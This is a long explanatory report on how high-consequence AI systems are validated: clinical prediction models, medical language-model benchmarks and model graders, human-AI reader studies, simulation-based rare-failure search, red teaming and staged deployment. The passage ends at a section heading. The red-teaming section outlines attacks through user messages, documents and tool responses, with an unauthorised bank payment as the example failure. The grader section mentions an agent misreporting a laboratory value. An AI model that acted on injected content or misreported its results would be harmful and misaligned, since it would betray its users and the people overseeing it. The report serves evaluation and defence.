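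Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

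The new version is clearly better, but it still needs local testing. The threshold score that identified 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, and they left out patients whose sepsis began in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted, the threshold would have caught about 42% of cases before sepsis began.

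The way testers count alarms can also change the result. Wong and colleagues first counted each visit once, as a success if the score passed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. They then judged every score separately, and sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of the high scores. The first method is more useful to a hospital that puts patients on a watch list, and the second to one that sends a nurse immediately at each alarm.

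The four health systems were already using the new version's alarms, and this may have affected which patients were labeled septic. A patient counted as septic only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt staff to order them, so it could be counted as correct partly because it went off. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the health systems started using the new version, which makes a large effect on the labels less likely.

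A silent test avoids this problem by running the model on live patients without showing staff the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, using a version trained on the group's earlier records. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, as defined in its training, and 11% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. The model's scores, which run from 0 to 100, were not probabilities of sepsis.

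Neither study shows whether the model saves lives. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Vaidya in 2026 that the company recommends local testing, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally.

### Language models that give medical advice

Testers can compare the number a sepsis model gives with what happened to the patient. Language models are harder to score this way because they write free text, and several answers may be acceptable. Testers therefore ask experts to write a rubric for each case that lists what a good answer should include or avoid, often with each item weighted by importance.

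*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. The cases retain the gaps in context and distracting details that writers of exam questions usually remove. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Each action received three ratings of how its benefit compared with its harm.

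The researchers tested 20 recent language models and four medical tools that look up sources before they answer. Depending on the system, they made an error that could cause severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test, so a rubric that only penalised wrong statements would not have counted most of them. For comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, although doing better than that is a very low standard for medical advice.

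Language models may have seen a published test during training, so Wu and colleagues published some cases and kept others private. Models scored nearly the same on both sets. To check that this comparison could detect memorisation, they had two models memorise the public cases. Those models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, a pattern that no other model showed.

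Testing the model alone can overestimate how well the product performs. The researchers typed about a tenth of the test into the products by hand, and these scores were lower than the scores from automated access wherever they could compare them. They ran the two kinds of test at different times, so updates to the products may explain part of the difference.

Testers need to run each case several times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two systems both average 90 correct answers on 100 cases. One always fails the same ten cases, while the other has a 10% chance of failing each case. If testers run every case five times, the first system gets 90 cases right in all five runs, and the second only about 59. The first system's failures are easier to find and guard against, while the second could give bad advice on any case.

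Testers should also vary the wording. NOHARM includes 1,000 variants of its cases, with changes to details that should not affect the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants, but scores fell less for the tools that look up sources than for the general models.

### When a model does the grading

Expert doctors are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of answers, so testers often use a second language model as the grader. The grader makes its own errors, some of which depend on the information it is given.

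*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used records of AI agents correctly completing tasks in a simulated hospital system, plus some correct records written by a script. Ghafouri inserted one error into each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check, to make 416 faulty records. Six language models then graded the faulty and correct versions separately. When the models saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones.

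The graders did much better when they could see the agent's actions and the hospital system's replies, catching most of the errors and flagging only 6% to 8% of the correct records. Also showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve their grading overall, and made them worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a laboratory value. The benchmark's original grading program accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check. A combination of language models and a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 97% of the inserted errors. Errors that agents make on their own may be harder to catch.

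As with tests for a rare illness, most of a grader's flags can be wrong when unsafe answers are rare. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a grader with three doctors on 120 medical answers. At least two of the doctors considered 6.7% of the answers unsafe, while the grader flagged 44%. It caught every unsafe answer, but only 15% of its flags were right. Such a grader could select answers for doctors to review, but the share of answers it flags would be useless as a measure of safety.

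Doctors' ratings can also be unreliable. In the same study, one doctor rated 6% of the answers in the first batch unsafe and 88% in the second, giving nearly identical reasons throughout. The researchers discarded those ratings. Careful doctors also disagree with each other. *MedHELM* (2025) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found 0.47 between a panel of language models and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. The panel did as well as a typical clinician, but both figures are too low to settle a close comparison between two products.

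A grader can also agree well with doctors on average but poorly on the criterion that matters most. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking agreement separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison in which the best of five graders matched the doctors' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader may also share the blind spots of the model it grades, especially if the same company built both. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, addresses this by also reporting the model's rank under a second grader. It has each candidate grader mark the same answers three times and rejects any that gives the same verdict on fewer than 90% of items. A grader that passes this consistency check can still give wrong verdicts.

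### Testing a person and an AI together

An AI adviser helps only if people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. In a reader study, doctors interpret the same recorded cases with and without the AI. The cases have known answers, so researchers can see when the AI changed a doctor's mind and whether the change was for the better.

Some cases should include wrong advice, because a good AI makes too few errors for a small study to show how doctors respond to them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

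| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when one's own judgement would have been better. The experiment shows that over-reliance can be severe, but not how often it harms patients, because the AI was simulated and no patient's care depended on the readings.

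*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that showing users the AI's reasons does not reliably reduce over-reliance and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. A company that relies on explanations as a safeguard should therefore test them on wrong outputs too.

People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

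Wu and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a randomised study of 101 US doctors on the NOHARM cases. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with a language model and two with any tool they liked. The doctors' plans were better when AI was available, but assisted doctors scored below many of the AI systems alone. The doctors often left out useful actions that the AI had suggested. If they had included those actions, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the AI's.

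These trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence has this limitation, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives. In trials with real patients, researchers often don't know which decisions were right. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. It found no detectable difference and took this as evidence that the doctors had not just copied the chatbot. The result does support that conclusion, but it would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

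If a car or other machine can hand control back to a person, testers also have to measure how long the person takes to regain control. They can do this in a simulator, timing each driver from the warning until the driver is steering safely, rather than only until they grab the wheel. The slowest drivers matter more than the average. Suppose a car gives ten seconds' warning and drivers need five on average, but one in 50 needs more than ten. If a fleet issues 100,000 warnings a year, drivers won't be ready in time for 2,000 of them, so the car must be able to stop safely without help. The tests should include long, uneventful drives, because a volunteer who expects a warning will react faster than a driver who has been reading for an hour.

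*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how researchers study people working with AI and found that they most often use subjective ratings, such as how much users trust the system. These ratings are easier to collect than evidence of whether users catch the AI's mistakes, but they can miss those failures. The radiologists who followed the wrong suggestions might still have rated that AI as excellent.

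### The MASAI breast-screening trial

A randomised trial in routine care can show whether an AI system improves results for patients. The Swedish MASAI trial, one of the largest such trials, randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other group, the AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

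The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Counting them took two years of follow-up. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the standard method, which the researchers defined in advance as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher.

| | With AI | Without AI |
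|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 cases with AI and 93 without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

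The evidence for other benefits is stronger. According to Lund University, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Specificity did not fall, which means the rate of false alarms did not rise.

The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation, however. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Together with the number of interval cancers, the sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers found, but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have spared some women a dangerous illness, but other tumours might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up isn't long enough to distinguish between these cases.

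The result applies to screening programmes where two radiologists would otherwise read every mammogram and at least one still does. A clinic that let the AI clear women without a radiologist reading their mammograms would need a new trial, even if it used the same software.

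## Simulation and the search for rare failures

A recorded case can show whether the forklift's model detects a kneeling worker, but not whether the forklift then stops in time, because the recording stays the same whatever the forklift does. A simulator calculates how the forklift, its load and the worker move after each decision. Developers can repeat the same near-collision thousands of times without endangering anyone. Makers of vehicles and aircraft use simulation mainly for emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to test in real traffic.

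### Where scenarios come from

A scenario describes one situation and how it unfolds, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van while a car approaches at 30 mph. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how Waymo assembled more than 13,000 scenarios before starting driverless taxi services in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The scenarios cover emergencies that another road user causes. Waymo tests for sensor failures separately. The scenarios have four main origins:

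- Engineers list combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road features. They drop those that can't lead to a conflict or that lie outside the operating domain.
- National crash databases reveal types of crash that the list lacks. They contain little about the seconds before impact, so Waymo also uses video and sensor recordings of human drivers' crashes and near misses.
- Logs from Waymo's test cars show what is common in a new area. San Francisco and downtown Phoenix had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as the suburbs where Waymo already operated, so the company added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road.
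- Engineers generate variants by changing speeds, distances and timing.

According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), users of academic search methods generally choose which features of a scenario to vary without consulting crash records.

### How a developer runs them

Waymo's most common method starts on a closed test track. Drivers act out a safe version of a scenario, with mannequins in place of people where necessary, and the car records its sensor data. Engineers feed this data to each new version of the software. They can change the other vehicles' positions or speeds to turn the safe version into an emergency. For situations too dangerous or impractical to act out, such as high-speed conflicts, engineers generate the sensor data artificially.

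The simulated car runs the same perception, prediction and planning software as the real one. It could still react faster than the real car, because the simulation can pause until a slow calculation finishes. Waymo therefore delays each software module by its 95th-percentile running time on the road.

Waymo tests its software against a simulated human driver who is sober and always watching the conflict, with reaction times based on recordings of real drivers. To pass, the software must cause no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the simulated human in each of 35 groups of scenarios, divided by type of conflict. The software passed. Engineers favour scenarios in which the simulated human sometimes crashes and sometimes doesn't, since a crash that nobody could avoid doesn't help compare the drivers.

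### Counting coverage

The number of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage because thousands of them may be nearly alike. Waymo checked its collection against events from test driving. When a test driver takes over, the company simulates what the car would have done otherwise. Kusano and colleagues report that 106 of 419 such simulated collisions, or 25%, had no counterpart in the collection. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway unexpectedly. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but this check can only reveal gaps that test driving exposes.

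Mathematical measures of test coverage treat each scenario as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as speed and distance. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes two of these measures. Dispersion is the size of the largest region without a test. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space.

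Both measures depend on which features the engineers chose. If none of the features distinguishes scooter riders from pedestrians, a test programme can achieve full coverage without testing any scooter riders. Adding features multiplies the combinations to test, as it did for the forklift's images.

Neither a coverage score nor a pass in Waymo's programme gives a crash rate. Waymo deliberately doesn't weight its scenarios by how often they occur, so an emergency that happens once a decade can count as much as one that happens every week. Estimating a crash rate requires a model of how likely different conditions are, and many simulation runs with conditions sampled from that model.

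### The cost of random simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw conditions at random, run the simulation and count the failures, which engineers call Monte Carlo simulation. If the system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs, the expected number of failures is *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimate:

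relative error ≈ √((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

For rare failures, the relative standard error of the estimated failure probability is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs if the probability of failure is one in a million.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how long searching for rare failures takes. Researchers from Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics tested Torc's planning software, which decides how the truck moves. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They ran the simulation 2,000 times in about 26 hours and saw no collisions. A simple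 driver model common in academic research crashed in 40% of its runs, so finding that model's failures is weak evidence that a method will work on a commercial product.

At the same speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the researchers' price of $1.20 an hour. A large company could afford that once, on many machines, but not for every scenario and every new version of the software.

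*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), covers ways to find failures and estimate their probability with less computation. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The methods they survey treat the system as a black box. Testers change the conditions and observe the result, so the methods work on neural networks too large to analyse directly.

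### Falsification

Falsification is a search for any set of conditions that makes the system fail. For the forklift, it could work as follows.

1. The developer defines failure exactly, for example as the truck touching a person. For two aircraft, Corso and colleagues use being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically at the same moment.
2. The developer chooses what the search may change, such as when a worker steps out, how fast the worker walks and how far the camera misjudges the distance.
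3. The simulator runs one case, and a program scores it by how close it came to failure. Here the score is the smallest gap between truck and worker.
4. The search program changes the conditions slightly and runs the case again. It mostly keeps changes that shrink the gap, but sometimes accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck.
5. The search stops when the gap reaches zero or the computing budget runs out.

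The score makes this faster than random testing. If the gap is 2 metres when the worker steps out after three seconds and 1.2 metres when the worker steps out after two and a half, the smaller gap is a reason to try two seconds next. A pass or fail result alone would not show whether to try an earlier or later time.

Ordinary test runs can be good starting points for finding failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a tool called Foresee, which looks for near misses in simulations that ended safely and varies the conditions around them. Minimal changes turned many of these near misses into failures.

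A search for any failure may return one so unlikely that engineers have little reason to redesign the truck for it. For example, the truck might hit a worker who sprints backwards out of an aisle just as the camera misjudges the distance by three metres.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), it was first used to test a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft by finding the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision.

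1. The developer supplies a model of how likely each disturbance is. Small sensor errors might be common and large ones rare.
2. At each moment of the simulation, an adversary program chooses a disturbance.
3. The simulator moves forward one step and checks for a failure.
4. The adversary receives a score that is higher for likelier disturbances. If the run ends without a failure it receives a large penalty, which can grow with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other.
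5. Over many runs, the adversary learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as ordinary as possible.

The score in step 4 is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects the probability of the whole sequence. Two independent errors that each occur one time in ten have a joint probability of one in 100, so the adversary will select them over a single error that occurs one time in 1,000.

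Warner and colleagues tried this on Torc's planner. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which generates sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on those, and repeats the process.

| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | None | – |
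| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 95% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3% | $0.52 |

The computation figures exclude training, which took about nine hours for adaptive stress testing and thirteen for the diffusion method. Both methods choose sensor errors to cause crashes, so the percentages don't measure how often crashes would happen in normal operation.

The collisions that adaptive stress testing found were far less likely under the error model than those the diffusion method found, and they mostly followed a single pattern, even though adaptive stress testing looks much better in the table. The program was trained to find the most likely failure but instead learned to reproduce an unlikely one reliably. A company that used only this method might fix that pattern and overlook more likely ones.

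Collisions found this way also need to be sorted into those the planner could have avoided and those it could not. Of the nine from the diffusion method, the researchers classed four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can. They attributed the other five to the planner. The researchers did not examine whether any of these failures would occur on a real truck. Torc helped fund the study.

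### Importance sampling

A company that needs a failure probability can use importance sampling. It simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of conditions *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the developer simulates them, the estimate from *N* runs is:

estimated failure probability = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)] × *f*(*xᵢ*)

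Here *f*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight.

Suppose a car meets dense fog on one drive in 10,000 and crashes on 1% of those foggy drives. Assume for now that it never crashes in clear weather. Its crash probability is then one in a million per drive.

1. The developer simulates fog in half of the runs instead of one in 10,000.
2. Each foggy run gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Each clear run gets a weight of 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2.
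3. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 are foggy and about 100 of those end in a crash.
4. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is one in a million.

The relative error is about 10%, as it would be after 100 million random runs, for one five-thousandth of the computation.

The saving depends on knowing which conditions produce failures. Suppose the car also crashes once in every million clear drives, so that the true probability is two in a million. The 10,000 clear runs have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. Otherwise, the estimate will be about half the true value, with no sign of a problem in the results. If a clear-weather crash occurs, its weight of 2 makes the estimate about 50 times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions, but a company that runs the method once can't rely on that.

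Corso and colleagues show that the best choice of *q* would simulate only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Developers can't construct it exactly, because that requires the failure probability they are trying to estimate. They instead approximate it from failures they have already found, which falsification or adaptive stress testing can supply. The assurance company DNV describes such a sequence in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which is to find the region where failures are likely, concentrate the tests there, and then certify the resulting probability statistically.

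### What simulation cannot show

More runs reduce the random error in an estimate but don't correct mistakes in the simulation's assumptions. If dense fog affects one drive in 1,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the car in the example crashes ten times as often as estimated. A hundred million runs would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. The estimate also omits scenarios that nobody thought of, such as the unexpected exits from driveways in Waymo's review.

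The simulator may also be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses real failures, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't occur in reality. A simulator that gives wet roads too much grip causes false confidence, because the simulated car stops in time when a real one might not. False alarms waste engineers' effort but are less dangerous.

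Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 reported measures of sensor data or perception, and only 34 reported a safety outcome such as collisions or near misses. Realistic images are useful, but they don't establish that a car that avoids a pedestrian in simulation will do so on the road. The review covers peer-reviewed research, so companies may have better evidence that they haven't published.

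### Checking a simulator against real tests

A direct way to check a simulation is to run the same scenario in the real world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes this check with a self-driving car on a test track. The researchers took two tests that had failed in simulation and ran them on the track eight times in total. Five runs were unsafe, including one collision in which the car braked for a pedestrian and then kept inching forward.

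Simulation had therefore led them to real failures, but distances in simulation often differed from those on the track. In one test that was safe in simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while on the track it came within 1.94 metres. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres between track runs, so one run that matched the simulation would prove little. Even if the eight runs were independent, five unsafe ones would be compatible with a true share of unsafe runs anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

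Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software. Waymo requires the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, so that the simulation errs towards braking too late. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator is conservative in this sense.

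However, comparing totals can hide errors that cancel out. A simulator could miss one real collision, predict another that didn't happen, and still pass. The car may hit something during these tests, so Waymo uses only soft targets, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. The check therefore doesn't cover conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of Waymo's scenarios.

A simulator can be accurate for one quantity and inaccurate for another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real high-speed turns. The car's largest sideways slip angle was 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation. Its top speed was 5.6 metres per second in reality and 12.8 in simulation, so the researchers had to adjust for speed before comparing how fast the car rotated. A developer therefore has to validate a simulator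 separately for each quantity that the safety argument uses.

The truck developer Waabi reports an average realism score of 99.7% for its simulator. The company reconstructs real drives in simulation and measures how far the simulated truck's path differs from the real one. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew (2025) that a match across very many situations would essentially prove that simulation and reality don't differ. That goes too far for rare failures, because most driving is uneventful and a simulator could have an excellent average but still be wrong about emergency braking on ice.

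#### Combining simulated and real results

Paired tests can also correct a simulator's results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the average over many simulated drives and adjusts it by the differences between real and simulated versions of the same drives. With *n* pairs, *k* additional simulated drives and a correlation of *ρ* between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction *ρ*² × *k* / (*n* + *k*).

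Researchers, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, combined real and simulated drives to estimate how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. They used 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated version, and 781 additional simulated drives. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995. Adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%, and matching that precision without them would have taken 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot trying to walk at a set speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator saved practically no real tests. The researchers stress that the method estimates average performance, so a company can't use it to reduce its testing for rare crashes.

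*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method for finding failures that uses a few real results to correct the simulator's predictions, then selects the next real tests. The method found up to twice as many failures as random selection and other adaptive methods.

If real tests are unavailable, developers can compare simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as genuine only if it occurs in three different simulators. This should remove many false alarms. It does not prevent false confidence, because a real failure that none of the simulators reproduces goes undetected. The rule may also discard a real failure that only the most realistic simulator reproduces.

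### Red teaming for language models

Developers of language-model systems run a similar search, called red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave unsafely. They vary the user's messages, the documents the system reads and the responses it receives from other software. As in falsification, the developers have to define failure beforehand. For a bank's assistant, failure could be making a payment the customer did not authorise.

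The choice of attackers affects what a red team finds. Employees know the system's weak points but may share its designers' assumptions, which outsiders are more likely to question. Specialists recognise harm that others overlook. A pharmacist, for example, will notice a dangerous dose in an otherwise sensible answer. Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people, but they tend to repeat the kinds of attack they were built for. A high-consequence system needs a mixture of these attackers, and the test report should record how much time, information and access each group had.

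Counting the findings is harder than in a crash simulation. Suppose ten testers each make 100 attempts against the bank's assistant, and 20 attempts succeed. If 18 of those exploit the same weakness, the team has found at most three weaknesses to fix, although the number of successful attempts still shows how easy the system is to break. The team also needs to rate severity separately, because one unauthorised transfer of a customer's savings matters more than ten wrongly displayed balances.

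The 2% in this example is the success rate of attacks, not the failure rate for ordinary customers, most of whom aren't attacking the assistant. That rate understates the danger from a persistent criminal. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

A red team that finds no failures provides only weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 random conversations contained no failures, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about three in 1,000, or 300 failures a day in a service that handles 100,000 conversations daily. But a red team's attempts aren't a random sample of future use, so even this limit doesn't apply. Testers with similar training try similar things, and 1,000 attempts may contain only a few dozen different ideas. After release, attackers will have more time than the testers had, and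 they can learn from each other.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can fail even when no one is attacking it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. It applies importance sampling, drawing outputs from a distribution in which failures are more common and then reweighting them. As in the fog example, the estimate can be badly wrong if that distribution rarely produces some type of failure that the original model does produce. The estimate also doesn't cover what a determined attacker could achieve.

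Organisers can test the red team itself by building known weaknesses into a copy of the system without telling the testers. If the testers find only two out of ten, a clean result on the real system is very weak evidence that it is safe.

Another way to estimate how many weaknesses remain is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists. If each finds 20 weaknesses and five appear on both lists, the second team found a quarter of the first team's weaknesses. That suggests each team finds about a quarter of all weaknesses, so the total would be around 80. The teams found 35 between them, which leaves about 45 undiscovered. The calculation assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but some are harder to find than others, so the true total is probably higher.

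## Staged deployment and evidence from live operation

Testing does not find every weakness, so companies usually release a high-consequence system in stages and extend its use as evidence builds up. Staging limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. If an AI harms one patient in 1,000, a trial on 500 patients will most likely harm one person or none, while a release to 100,000 will harm about 100.

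### The stages of a release

For the driverless forklift, the stages could look like this.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | People drive the trucks while the model runs alongside, and the company logs when it would have braked | The model detects everyone in 30,000 encounters with people |
| Supervised use | The truck drives itself, and a person on board can stop it | The person on board has not had to prevent a collision for 10,000 hours |
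| Limited release | Five trucks run with nobody on board, at low speed, in the widest aisles | A year without injuries and with few false stops |
| Wider release | The company adds trucks, aisles and sites in small groups | Each new site begins again with silent running |

Silent running is harmless because nobody acts on the output, as in the silent test of the sepsis model in Massachusetts. For the same reason, it can't show how workers will behave around a truck that drives itself. In supervised use, the person on board prevents accidents that would otherwise appear in the accident record, so the company has to count interventions and work out what each one prevented, as Waymo does in simulation.

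A limited release usually starts in the easiest conditions, so a good record there is weak evidence about harder ones. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It had to add test scenarios for San Francisco's more crowded streets before opening there.

A company should write down the conditions for advancing before each stage begins, because managers who want to launch may otherwise decide that a disappointing result is good enough. It also needs a condition for going back a stage, such as a single injury or a sudden rise in interventions.

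### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, a state office can relax a rule for one AI product for a limited time if the regulator for that field agrees. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

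1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without one, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. A rate that high may be tolerable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs.

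The weekly sample is a weaker check. Suppose it contains 20 prescriptions and the AI makes a serious error in one of every 200. Each week's sample then has about a 10% chance of including an error, and it would take about seven weeks to have an even chance of finding one.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an AI ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, as well as treat enough patients, and a company that misses a benchmark can't advance. Companies may propose benchmarks, but the office and the regulator must approve them. Agreement can be misleading if physicians see the AI's recommendation first, since even experienced radiologists have often accepted wrong suggestions. A stricter test would have physicians record their own decision before seeing the AI's.

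An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers refills of existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At first, Doctronic could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, even if 200 were for blood pressure and only two were for some other group of drugs. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group before that group moves to lighter review. It also removed butalbital (a sedative used for headaches) and flecainide (which controls heart rhythm) from the list.

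In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended in a letter that the Doctronic pilot be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

The state's evidence includes Doctronic's own comparisons of the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians. In these comparisons, the reported incidents were rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The state office says it verifies the key figures in companies' monthly reports, but the reports would not include incidents that neither the company nor a patient noticed. The later stages are meant to reduce human review, so the dispute is largely about whether the remaining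 checks would detect a decline in the AI's performance soon enough.

### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

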